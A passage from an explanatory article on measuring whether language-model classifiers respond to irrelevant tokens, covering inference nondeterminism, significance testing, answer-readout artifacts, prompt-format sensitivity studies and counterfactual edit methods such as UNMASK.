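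These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary classification, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and randomized their order between runs. GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the changes in order may have caused some of the disagreement.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable token every time. Many testers expect this to give identical outputs, and sometimes it does. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three language models each sorted German survey answers into categories twice. Mistral NeMo produced identical results both times. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close, with agreement coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement).

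A language-model judge in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) was less steady. When the researchers reran the identical configuration at temperature zero, 93% to 97% of the labels stayed the same. A date edit that changed 5% of that judge's labels would therefore be within the usual variation. Rewording the judge's instructions had a much larger effect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.90 for the reruns but about 0.70 between the reworded version and the original.

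The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they do a calculation can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Number formats with more digits reduce rounding error, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, but they don't guarantee identical results.

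Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of the additions would differ between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the difference to batch size. A shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but batch size is a better explanation because the usual software for running language models gives the same result every time if it processes the same group of requests.

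The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26.

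A classifier that answers with a single label can diverge at only one token, but one that reasons in writing first may have hundreds of chances to diverge. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five open-weight models, mostly where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. These changes add up over a long answer. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's answers to school mathematics problems when generated alone and in a batch of 32. Without their proposed remedy, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token, though many of those differences would not change the final answer.

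Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured how much batching changes the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. If the two tokens are a classifier's two labels, the gap is the log-odds. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in a 16-bit number format common in deployed systems. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.084, and only one in a thousand exceeded 0.375. Changes of these two sizes would move a message's score of 0.50 by about 0.02 and 0.09.

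The support message's shift of 1.5 is four times the larger of those. Batching is very unlikely to explain the swing if the tester read the score directly from the token probabilities and larger models behave similarly. It would explain a swing of 0.03 much better. In a 32-bit format, the noise almost disappeared, and batching changed none of 32,640 tokens.

Similar experiments on larger models also support using log-odds for the noise floor. Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran prompts 50 times each on four models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). The noise in the logits was about the same whatever the token's probability. The noise in the probabilities was substantial between 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny near 0 and 1, as expected from the sigmoid. A tester who knows the noise in log-odds can therefore estimate the noise in the score by multiplying by p(1 − p).

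The studies disagree about batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. They also found that the noise can disappear at some input lengths. With inputs of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried, but with 384 tokens and a batch of eight, it changed more than half of the gaps. It is safer to measure the noise floor on the actual messages and server, alternating edited and unedited versions so that both are run under the same traffic.

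### A significance test for one token

A tester can also calculate how often noise alone would produce a swing as large as the one observed. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this for each token in a prompt, without access to the model's internals. Their test works on free text as well as labels:

1. Replace the token with a near neighbour. The researchers used synonyms that GPT-4 supplied.
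2. Run the original prompt 40 times and the altered prompt 40 times, at a temperature of 1.
3. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two wordings of the same advice then count as nearly the same response.
4. Compare the original responses with one another. The similarities between them form the null distribution, which describes how much the responses vary when the prompt stays the same.
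5. Compare the original responses with the altered ones. These similarities form the swapped-token distribution.
6. Calculate the effect size as an energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two groups of responses, minus the average distance within each group. It is close to zero if the groups are alike.
7. Pool all 80 responses, deal them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculate the energy distance. Repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

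The test is simpler for a classifier that outputs labels, because the tester can use the difference between two shares instead of the energy distance. Suppose the support classifier answers "urgent" in 20 of 40 runs with the date 3 June and in 33 of 40 with 30 June. If the tester repeatedly shuffles the 80 answers between the two dates, a gap at least that large in either direction appears in only about four of every 1,000 shuffles. The date almost certainly affects the output for this message.

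The test has to shuffle the responses rather than their similarities. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), the same three researchers explain that shuffling the similarities would be invalid because each response contributes to many of them, which makes them correlated.

One weakness of the token-level test is that it averages the p-values over all the synonyms. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and three others have 0.6, the average is 0.45, so the test misses the synonym that changed the responses. Averaging also loses the usual guarantee that a token with no effect will get a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time.

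A high p-value can simply mean there were too few runs. In the paper's medical example, the five words with the largest effects all had p-values above 0.05. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but it is fairly weak evidence. For a classifier with a true rate near 0.5, 40 runs per condition give a standard error of 0.11 for the difference between conditions, so the test would usually miss a real swing of 0.1.

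### Testing many tokens at once

At the 5% level, a token with no effect has a 5% chance of looking significant. If a tester checks 200 such tokens, about ten will look significant by chance. With 20 fresh runs per condition and a true rate of 0.5, there is roughly a 70% chance that noise alone will produce a swing of 0.45 or more for at least one of the 200 tokens, which the tester could then mistakenly report as a real effect.

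The p-value of 0.004 for the support message is strong evidence if the tester suspected the date from the start. The evidence is much weaker if the tester picked the date because it had the most striking result of 200 tokens, since 200 inert tokens would produce an average of 0.8 results that extreme.

The strictest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. False-discovery control is more lenient, allowing some false alarms but limiting their expected share among the flagged tokens.

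Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. The tester then finds the last position at which the p-value is within its limit, and flags that token and all those before it. With 200 tokens and q = 0.05, the list might begin like this:

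| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.00125 |

If all the later p-values are also above their limits, the tester flags four tokens. The Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first. If none of the 200 tokens has any effect, the procedure flags nothing at least 95% of the time. These guarantees hold for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated tests. A tester who compares every altered message with the same 40 original runs should be more cautious, because an unusual set of original runs would affect every comparison.

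The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* calculates the p-value as (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and c is how many matched or exceeded the real result. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. No token could pass the Bonferroni limit, and the false-discovery procedure could flag tokens only in groups of eight or more. Extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse the same responses, and 3,999 are enough to reach 0.00025.

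Any token that survives is worth testing again with fresh runs, because the tester selected it partly for its large swing and the first estimate is probably too high. More runs also make smaller effects statistically significant. With 10,000 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 0.007, so a swing of 0.03 is almost certainly real even if it changes hardly any of the desk's decisions.

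## Could the way of reading the answer produce the swing?

Even if a swing repeats across runs, it may come from the step that turns the model's output into a label. Software converts the model's token probabilities, or the text it writes, into "urgent" or "not urgent". If the conversion is poor, changing the date can change the score even when anyone reading the two full replies would find the same answer in both.

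This mainly concerns prompted models, because trained classifiers and activation probes give a number directly and leave the tester much less to misread.

### Comparing label probabilities

In a label-probability readout, the tester ends the prompt where the answer should begin and looks up the probabilities of the label tokens at that point, so the model doesn't have to write anything. To get a score, the tester rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their two continuations. The desk's two labels begin with the tokens "urgent" and "not".

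Suppose that with the date 3 June, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.0004 and "not" a probability of 0.0006. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "urgent" a score of 0.40. With 30 June, the two probabilities are swapped, the score becomes 0.60, and the desk calls the engineer. Yet for both dates the model puts 99.9% of its probability on other tokens, such as "This" or "Based", because it is about to write a sentence. The scores would be the same if the probabilities of "urgent" and "not" were 0.40 and 0.60 instead.

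The log-odds moved by 0.81, nearly ten times the standard deviation that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured for batching, so rounding noise doesn't explain the change. The ratio between the probabilities of two very unlikely tokens did change, but that ratio may have little to do with the reply the model would have written. "Not" could begin "Not enough information", and the full reply could be "This message is urgent" for both dates.

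Different spellings of a label cause a similar problem, because "urgent" and "Urgent" are separate tokens. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Date | "urgent" | "Urgent" | "not" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 June | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A tester who looks up only the lower-case tokens gets scores of 0.60 and 0.33 for the two dates. Adding the scores for the lower-case and capitalized spellings gives 0.60 for both dates, so the whole swing comes from leaving out the capitalized spelling.

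A space in the answer token can change a model's score as much as a capital letter can. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Some testers put a space after the colon and look up the token "D", while others stop at the colon and look up the token " D", which includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, including the space in the answer token raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, enough to move Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On another test, HellaSwag, the Qwen model gained more than 11 points. When one of the smaller models reasoned in writing before it answered, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

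The first token can also disagree with the rest of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often did not match what instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) went on to write, and that they depended more on the prompt's format than the written answers did. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust than first-token probabilities, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers, where the two were about equally robust. These models are old now, but it is easy to check a newer one for the same mismatch.

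### Matching labels in text

A text-matching readout searches the model's written reply for a label. The support desk's label "not urgent" contains its other label, "urgent", so a simple search would mark "This is not urgent" as urgent. Requiring that exactly one label appear doesn't help, because every "not urgent" reply contains both.

Researchers have built elaborate answer-reading software to avoid such mistakes. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), the software tries 12 text patterns, then looks for the wording of one of the answer choices, discarding matches near words such as "not" or "incorrect". If that also fails, it makes the model choose one of the valid label tokens. This step always produces a label, but it amounts to a label-probability readout. If a model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.0004 and "not" 0.0006, a forced choice between them would pick "urgent"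 40% of the time.

Missing labels can create a swing too. Suppose the desk runs the message 100 times under each date, and under both dates 60 of the replies mean that it is urgent. With 3 June, every reply begins with the label. With 30 June, 25 of the 60 urgent replies begin "This needs attention before the month closes" and never use the word "urgent". The software finds no label in those 25 and sends them to the ordinary queue. The score falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and the swing would be statistically significant because the date did change the text.

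Text matching isn't always this unreliable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 outputs per model by hand and found that its patterns had extracted the right answer in at least 98% of cases for every model. A missing label may also be the model's failure. Of 160 replies in which the software for *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found no answer, only two contained a valid one. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the answer choices or didn't answer at all, so better text matching could not have extracted a valid answer from them.

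### Early findings on formatting and spaces

Much of the evidence that made language models look fragile came from experiments with these readouts. The best-known study is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They wrote rules for generating equivalent prompt formats that differed only in separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering style, so "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" or "passage ::". They applied ten random formats to each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt, and tested models from the Llama-2 and Falcon families. The spread for each task was the accuracy under the best format minus that under the worst.

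The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. A spread depends on the best and worst formats, so it tends to grow with the number tested. Across 500 formats per task, the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B's accuracy was typically about 4 points, which is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary choice of format.

Those results used label probabilities. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the reply to begin with the correct label, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated with the share of replies that began with any valid label, right or wrong, and the correlation ranged from 0.64 for one Llama model to 0.96 for one Falcon model. So for Falcon especially, the formats with low accuracy were mostly those that stopped the model from beginning its reply with a label.

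In one task, the model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the answer was read from label probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when the answer was read by text matching. The two comparisons may have used different models or numbers of examples, so the reversal doesn't prove that the way of reading the answer was responsible. Still, it makes it hard to treat either result as a plain measure of how the colons affected the model's judgement.

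Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tried even smaller edits. They gave ChatGPT (the November 2023 version) 11,000 items from 11 tasks and asked for each answer as a Python list, which software can read easily. Adding one space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers. Their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, as it fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%, a net loss of about 22 correct answers.

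The experiment ran at temperature zero, but the main results include no repeat of the unedited prompt. About 5% of the answers changed, which is within the range that reruns alone produced for the judge in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, so the space itself may have had little effect. The Llama models in the study couldn't be tested this way because their software strips such spaces before the model receives the text.

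Another comparison in the same study bears more directly on how answers are read. Salinas and Morstatter asked ChatGPT to answer in JSON, another machine-readable format, and got 78.5% accuracy. When they sent the same prompts with a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON, accuracy fell to 73.2%, so a setting meant only to make answers easier to read also changed some of them.

### Letting another model read the answers

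Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that varied the wording of the instructions, the style of the answer options and the way they asked for a reply. They compared conventional scoring with a language-model judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and checked whether the tested model's reply matched the correct answer.

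On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was about 90%. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results.

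This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated how much templates affect average accuracy. It is weaker evidence about rigid text matching, because conventional scoring on the multiple-choice questions compared label probabilities before the model had written anything, whereas the judge read a written reply. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own way. On mathematics problems, where both methods read written answers, Hua and colleagues used conventional software that could recognize equivalent expressions. Its results were about as stable as the judge's, which suggests that carefully built software can score written answers reliably without a second language model.

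The improvement was also smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, where the rank correlation for the same four open-weight models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a figure of 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models that the conventional scoring left out.

Some sensitivity remained in the paper's own check with human readers, who marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Rigid automated reading can't explain the mixed results on the other 48%, because people had read the replies.

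Unanimity across 12 templates is a demanding standard, since one odd result breaks it. The agreement coefficient for these answers was 0.67, which implies that answers under two randomly chosen templates would differ in correctness on at most about 16% of questions. With only 50 questions, the 52% also has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the check misses switches from one wrong option to another, because both answers are incorrect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang likewise found that averages stayed steady while individual answers changed when they added irrelevant context.

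### Prompts that don't name the labels

The prompt can also make an answer hard to read. Many sensitivity studies reused very short prompts that present a text without explaining the task or listing the labels. A model that receives a film review followed by "Sentiment:" may answer "positive" or continue writing about the film.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared such minimal prompts with instruction prompts that state the task and the possible labels. They used ten prompts of each kind on three datasets: SST-2 (film sentiment), AG News (news topics) and MMLU. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. These are some of the results for base models with label probabilities, as average accuracy with the standard deviation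 across prompts in brackets:

| Model and dataset | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, SST-2 | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama-3.2, SST-2 | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama-2, AG News | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Better instructions clearly helped Llama-3.1 on sentiment and MMLU, but they made Llama-3.2 less accurate and less steady on sentiment, and they lowered the accuracy of all three base models on AG News. Including two worked examples per class helped more reliably, particularly with instruction-tuned models. With minimal prompts, the examples raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1's accuracy on SST-2 from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4. Calibration against an empty input helped less consistently.

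The readout made an even larger difference than the prompts. With minimal prompts, base Llama-3.1 scored 69.2% on SST-2 by label probabilities but 4.1% by text matching, because it seldom wrote a recognizable label. With instruction prompts, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points by label probabilities and 21.3 by text matching, so a tester using text matching would have found about five times as much sensitivity in the same model with the same prompts. Neither readout is more reliable for every model. Hua and colleagues, who tested instruction-tuned models, found label probabilities to be the unstable method. When Pecher and colleagues applied text matching to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 with instruction prompts, it scored 91.3% with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points.

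Under minimal prompts, the label probabilities were often between 0.00001 and 0.001, much like those in the invented support message. Pecher and colleagues suggest that decisions based on such small numbers may be close to random. Their results only partly support this. In every comparison between prompts of the same kind, the prompts that gave the labels more probability were more accurate. But on AG News, Llama-3.1 was more accurate with minimal prompts than with instruction prompts, even though it gave the four labels average probabilities of 0.00005 to 0.00025 under minimal prompts and 0.03 to 0.11 under instruction prompts. A tiny label probability is therefore a reason to check the written reply, but the ratio between two tiny probabilities can still be informative.

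Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations at each layer. For the two newer models, probes on the middle layers were accurate with both kinds of prompt, but accuracy fell in the last layers. They conclude that the models represent the right answer internally and lose it while producing the output. This is plausible, and if so, a probe on a middle layer would avoid some readout problems. However, they seem to have trained a separate probe for each prompt, so each probe could adapt to its own format. A deployed probe trained on one format might do worse on another. Sclar and colleagues used Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy, so those activations clearly depend on the format.

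### Which swings remain?

The readout can explain a swing when the model gives the labels very little probability, when it changes the spelling of its answer, or when software misses a valid reply. Many of the largest swings in average accuracy probably have one of these causes. The readout can't explain a swing when people read both full replies and find different answers, as they did on GPQA-Diamond. Swings that remain after a change of readout are also much harder to explain this way.

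Results from 2026 still differ on how much sensitivity is left. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested three models, including the large models Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, on 300 items with three wordings of the same request. Neither of its two scores moved by more than 2.9 points. This supports Hua and colleagues on averages, but doesn't show how many individual answers changed. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) found that prompt design still substantially affected how open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters filled in questionnaires.

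*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) treats prompt sensitivity as a well-documented weakness in the models themselves. Much of the evidence it reviews is old, though, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still somewhat sensitive. The fairest conclusion so far is probably that sensitivity shrinks in more capable models without disappearing, although few studies have tested the strongest current models with both ways of reading the answer.

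Reading the full reply doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), ChatGPT gave the same school essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the pupil as "White" and 0 when it described the pupil as "Black". Both scores appear in the text of the replies, so the way of reading them didn't produce the difference. But the example has only one reply per version, so ordinary variation between runs could have.

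### When the model is steady but the system isn't

The support desk's classifier consists of a model, a prompt and the code that reads the answer. If the date changes how the model phrases its reply and the code then fails to find the label, an urgent message goes to the ordinary queue. If this happens on an appreciable share of messages, the classifier is brittle, even if the model's verdict never changes. Hua and colleagues could therefore be right about the model even though the classifier is brittle.

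The distinction does matter for the repair, because retraining the model would waste money if a few more lines of code could recognize its replies. A second language model could also read the replies, but the judge in Hua and colleagues' experiments already had the correct answer, which the desk would not have. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), ChatGPT extracted the right letter from other models' replies only 66.4% of the time, compared with 95% for a script. Newer models should do much better, but a model that reads replies can itself be sensitive to wording. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions to two language models judging which of two answers was better, the majority verdict changed on several of ten questions, though that task is harder than finding a label.

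A model can also be sensitive without making the deployed system brittle. Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer may choose a format that works and keep it. The 76-point spread they found is a serious problem for anyone comparing models, but it matters little to a desk that never changes its template. Customers' messages, names and dates do vary, so the desk should test those.

To check whether the readout caused the swing for the support message, the tester can save the raw output for both dates and add up the probabilities of the label tokens in all their spellings. If the total is 97% both times and the written replies shift in the same direction as the scores, the readout is very unlikely to have produced the rise from 0.50 to 0.82. If the total is 0.1%, the tester should generate many written replies under each date and read a sample of them, including some in which the software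 found no label.

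## How can dependence on an irrelevant token be shown?

Suppose the support desk has ruled out noise and a faulty readout, and its message still scores 0.50 with the date 3 June and 0.82 with 30 June. Almost any edit might have moved the score, so to show that the classifier depends on the date, the tester has to repeat the result on many messages and show that the date itself caused the change.

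### Edits and placebos

The tester takes a sample of messages with a header such as "Account 48213, 3 June" and makes several versions of each:

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "Account 48213, 30 June" | Whether the score differs between two dates |
| Delete | "Account 48213" | Whether removing the date changes the score |
| Insert | "30 June" added to a message that had no date | Whether the date can move the score by itself |
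| Move | The date goes at the end of the message | Whether the effect depends on the date's position |
| Placebo | "Account 48231, 3 June" | How much any small edit to the header moves the score |

Replacement keeps the header looking normal, but it only compares two dates. A rise could mean that 30 June raises the score or that 3 June lowers it, and the tester would have to try a dozen dates to find out which. Deletion avoids that problem but leaves a header with no date, which may never have occurred in the training data. Insertion can check the result, because if 30 June raises the score by itself, adding it to undated messages should raise their scores too.

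Moving the date keeps every word of the message. If 30 June raises the score only when it appears in the header, the classifier has probably learned something about that field, and a customer's "by 30 June" in the message itself won't raise the score.

The placebo edit is the most important control, because an edited text is often less like the training data than the original. GPT-5.2's accuracy collapsed when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". Deleting half of another compound word in the same question would have helped to show how much of the collapse came from the damaged text. A good placebo is about as large as the real edit, is in the same place and is just as irrelevant. For the support desk, swapping two digits of the account number would work. Changing 3 June to 4 June would be a stricter test, because it changes the date field without involving the end of the month.

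Suppose that across 200 messages, changing the date to 30 June raises the log-odds by 1.5 on average, while the placebo raises them by 0.1. The tester subtracts the placebo's shift from the date's shift for each message, and the average difference is 1.4. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√200, or 0.085, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.6. The date clearly has an effect beyond the placebo's. If the placebo had raised the log-odds by 1.4, nearly all of the date's shift would have come from disturbing the header. The tester should also compare the average sizes of the shifts, ignoring direction, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an ordinary average.

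People who know the desk's work should then label the original and edited messages, without knowing which is which, to check that the edits haven't changed the correct label. They should also mark any message that reads oddly. The tester can use a language model to calculate the probability of each text and pick placebos about as improbable as the real edits.

### From word counts to a causal test

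This procedure works if the tester already suspects the date. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for what to suspect and the test. Their main experiment used RoBERTa and BERT, two older language models trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset. They chose old models because earlier research had established which surface patterns each one exploits.

They first gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, with the labels hidden. For each batch, they asked for up to five patterns that might predict the label without being logically necessary to it. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code for negation, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "never", "no" and "didn't". They then merged duplicates and discarded faulty code, which cut the 625 proposals to 172.

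The researchers next tested whether each pattern was associated with a label. They ran Fisher's exact test on 70% of the examples and controlled the false-discovery rate. The test gives the probability that an association at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance. Patterns that passed had to pass again on the other 30%, which removes many that looked strong only by luck. The researchers ranked the remaining patterns by how strong, common and precise they were, and kept ten.

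The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. The 21 negation words appear in 31.6% of contradictions and, judging from the other published figures, in about 14% of the remaining examples. The odds of finding one are therefore 0.46 in a contradiction and 0.16 elsewhere, and the ratio of the unrounded odds is 2.86. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "never" alone, but its detailed results give it for the whole set of words.

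The odds ratio of 2.86 describes the dataset and would be the same even if a model ignored negation words entirely. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore looked at examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" when the premise neither supports it nor rules it out. A model that relies on negation should predict "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the cue. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models. The screen works without editing the examples, but it doesn't isolate the cue's effect, because sentences with "not" may be harder for other reasons.

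The last step was a counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while preserving the correct label, and the code confirmed that the cue had gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then labelled the new pair without being told the intended answer. If an edit failed a check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated the change in the classifier's probability for the label that the cue predicts:

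Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

Comparing each text with its edited version removes most differences in topic and difficulty. A paired t-test compares the average change with its variation across pairs. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These four show the range of results:

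| Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | 421 | Both |
| Premise has "there", "was", "is" or "are"; hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | 78 | BERT |
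| Premise has "always", "all" or "every"; hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | 27 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the one the test didn't confirm for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association in the data needn't make a model depend on it. They are right in general, but this pattern is a poor example. BERT's probability fell almost as much as it did for negation words, and the test used only 27 pairs. By the paper's calculation, a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance at the 1% level would have required about 120 pairs.

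For the third pattern, the same 78 edited pairs changed BERT's probability (t = −3.13) but hardly changed RoBERTa's (t = −0.11). The odds ratio was identical for both models because they had trained on the same data.

### Was the cue responsible?

Ravuru and Srivastava describe no placebo edit. This gap matters because the original pairs came from BERT and RoBERTa's training data, and the models labeled them correctly. BERT may have given the correct label a high probability partly because it had trained on those exact sentences. If so, almost any rewrite could lower that probability. RoBERTa's weak response to some of the same rewrites is reassuring, although RoBERTa may just handle unfamiliar wording better.

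The results on film reviews are more reassuring. The researchers ran the procedure on BERT classifiers trained on two review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. The patterns were groups of sentiment words such as "stupid" and "terrible", and their odds ratios averaged about 5. The researchers had enough examples to test five groups on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and none passed. The average shift was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB, so rewriting a text evidently doesn't always lower the probability of its label. These figures come from a single training run of one model on each dataset.

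The paper suggests at one point that the sentiment classifiers have learned to ignore these words, which seems unlikely. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT could respond to those. A result of zero therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on one particular group of words when the rest of the review makes the same point, but it may still use "terrible" whenever the word appears.

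Using language models to make and check the edits keeps the cost under $10 for the inference dataset, but it introduces errors. In one audit, a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label. For the inference pairs, the figure was 45 out of 50. The other five had softened or narrowed the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edited pair in ten is a weaker contradiction, and a good classifier lowers its probability by 30 points on each, the average falls by 3 points, which is the paper's threshold for confirmation. Such errors couldn't explain the 15-point fall for shared words, but they could account for a substantial part of the 7.9-point fall for negation.

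Some errors could instead make the dependence look smaller than it is. In the paper's example edit, the original hypothesis claims that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The rewritten version says the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". Edits like this one will hide some of the dependence if BERT responds to negation in general, since the negation is still there.

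The same edit also removed four overlapping patterns at once. GPT-4o removed patterns together whenever an example contained several, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured fall as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. They also tried removing patterns one at a time from online comments, using a classifier that detects toxicity. All ten patterns found in those comments had passed when removed together with others, but interjections failed for BERT when removed alone.

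The toxicity results also show that dependence needn't be spurious. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, cutting BERT's toxicity score by 67 points, but most people would want a toxicity classifier to respond to insults. Reliance on frequent use of "you" is more plausibly a fault, and removing that pattern together with others cut the score by 40 points.

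Some of the best support for the inference results comes from HANS, the test set of misleading word overlaps. When the researchers retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the most effective method. Faulty edits can't explain that improvement, because GPT-4o didn't write the HANS sentences.

### Planted cues

A detection method is hard to judge when nobody knows what the classifier depends on. Some researchers therefore plant an artificial cue in the training data and check whether the method finds it.

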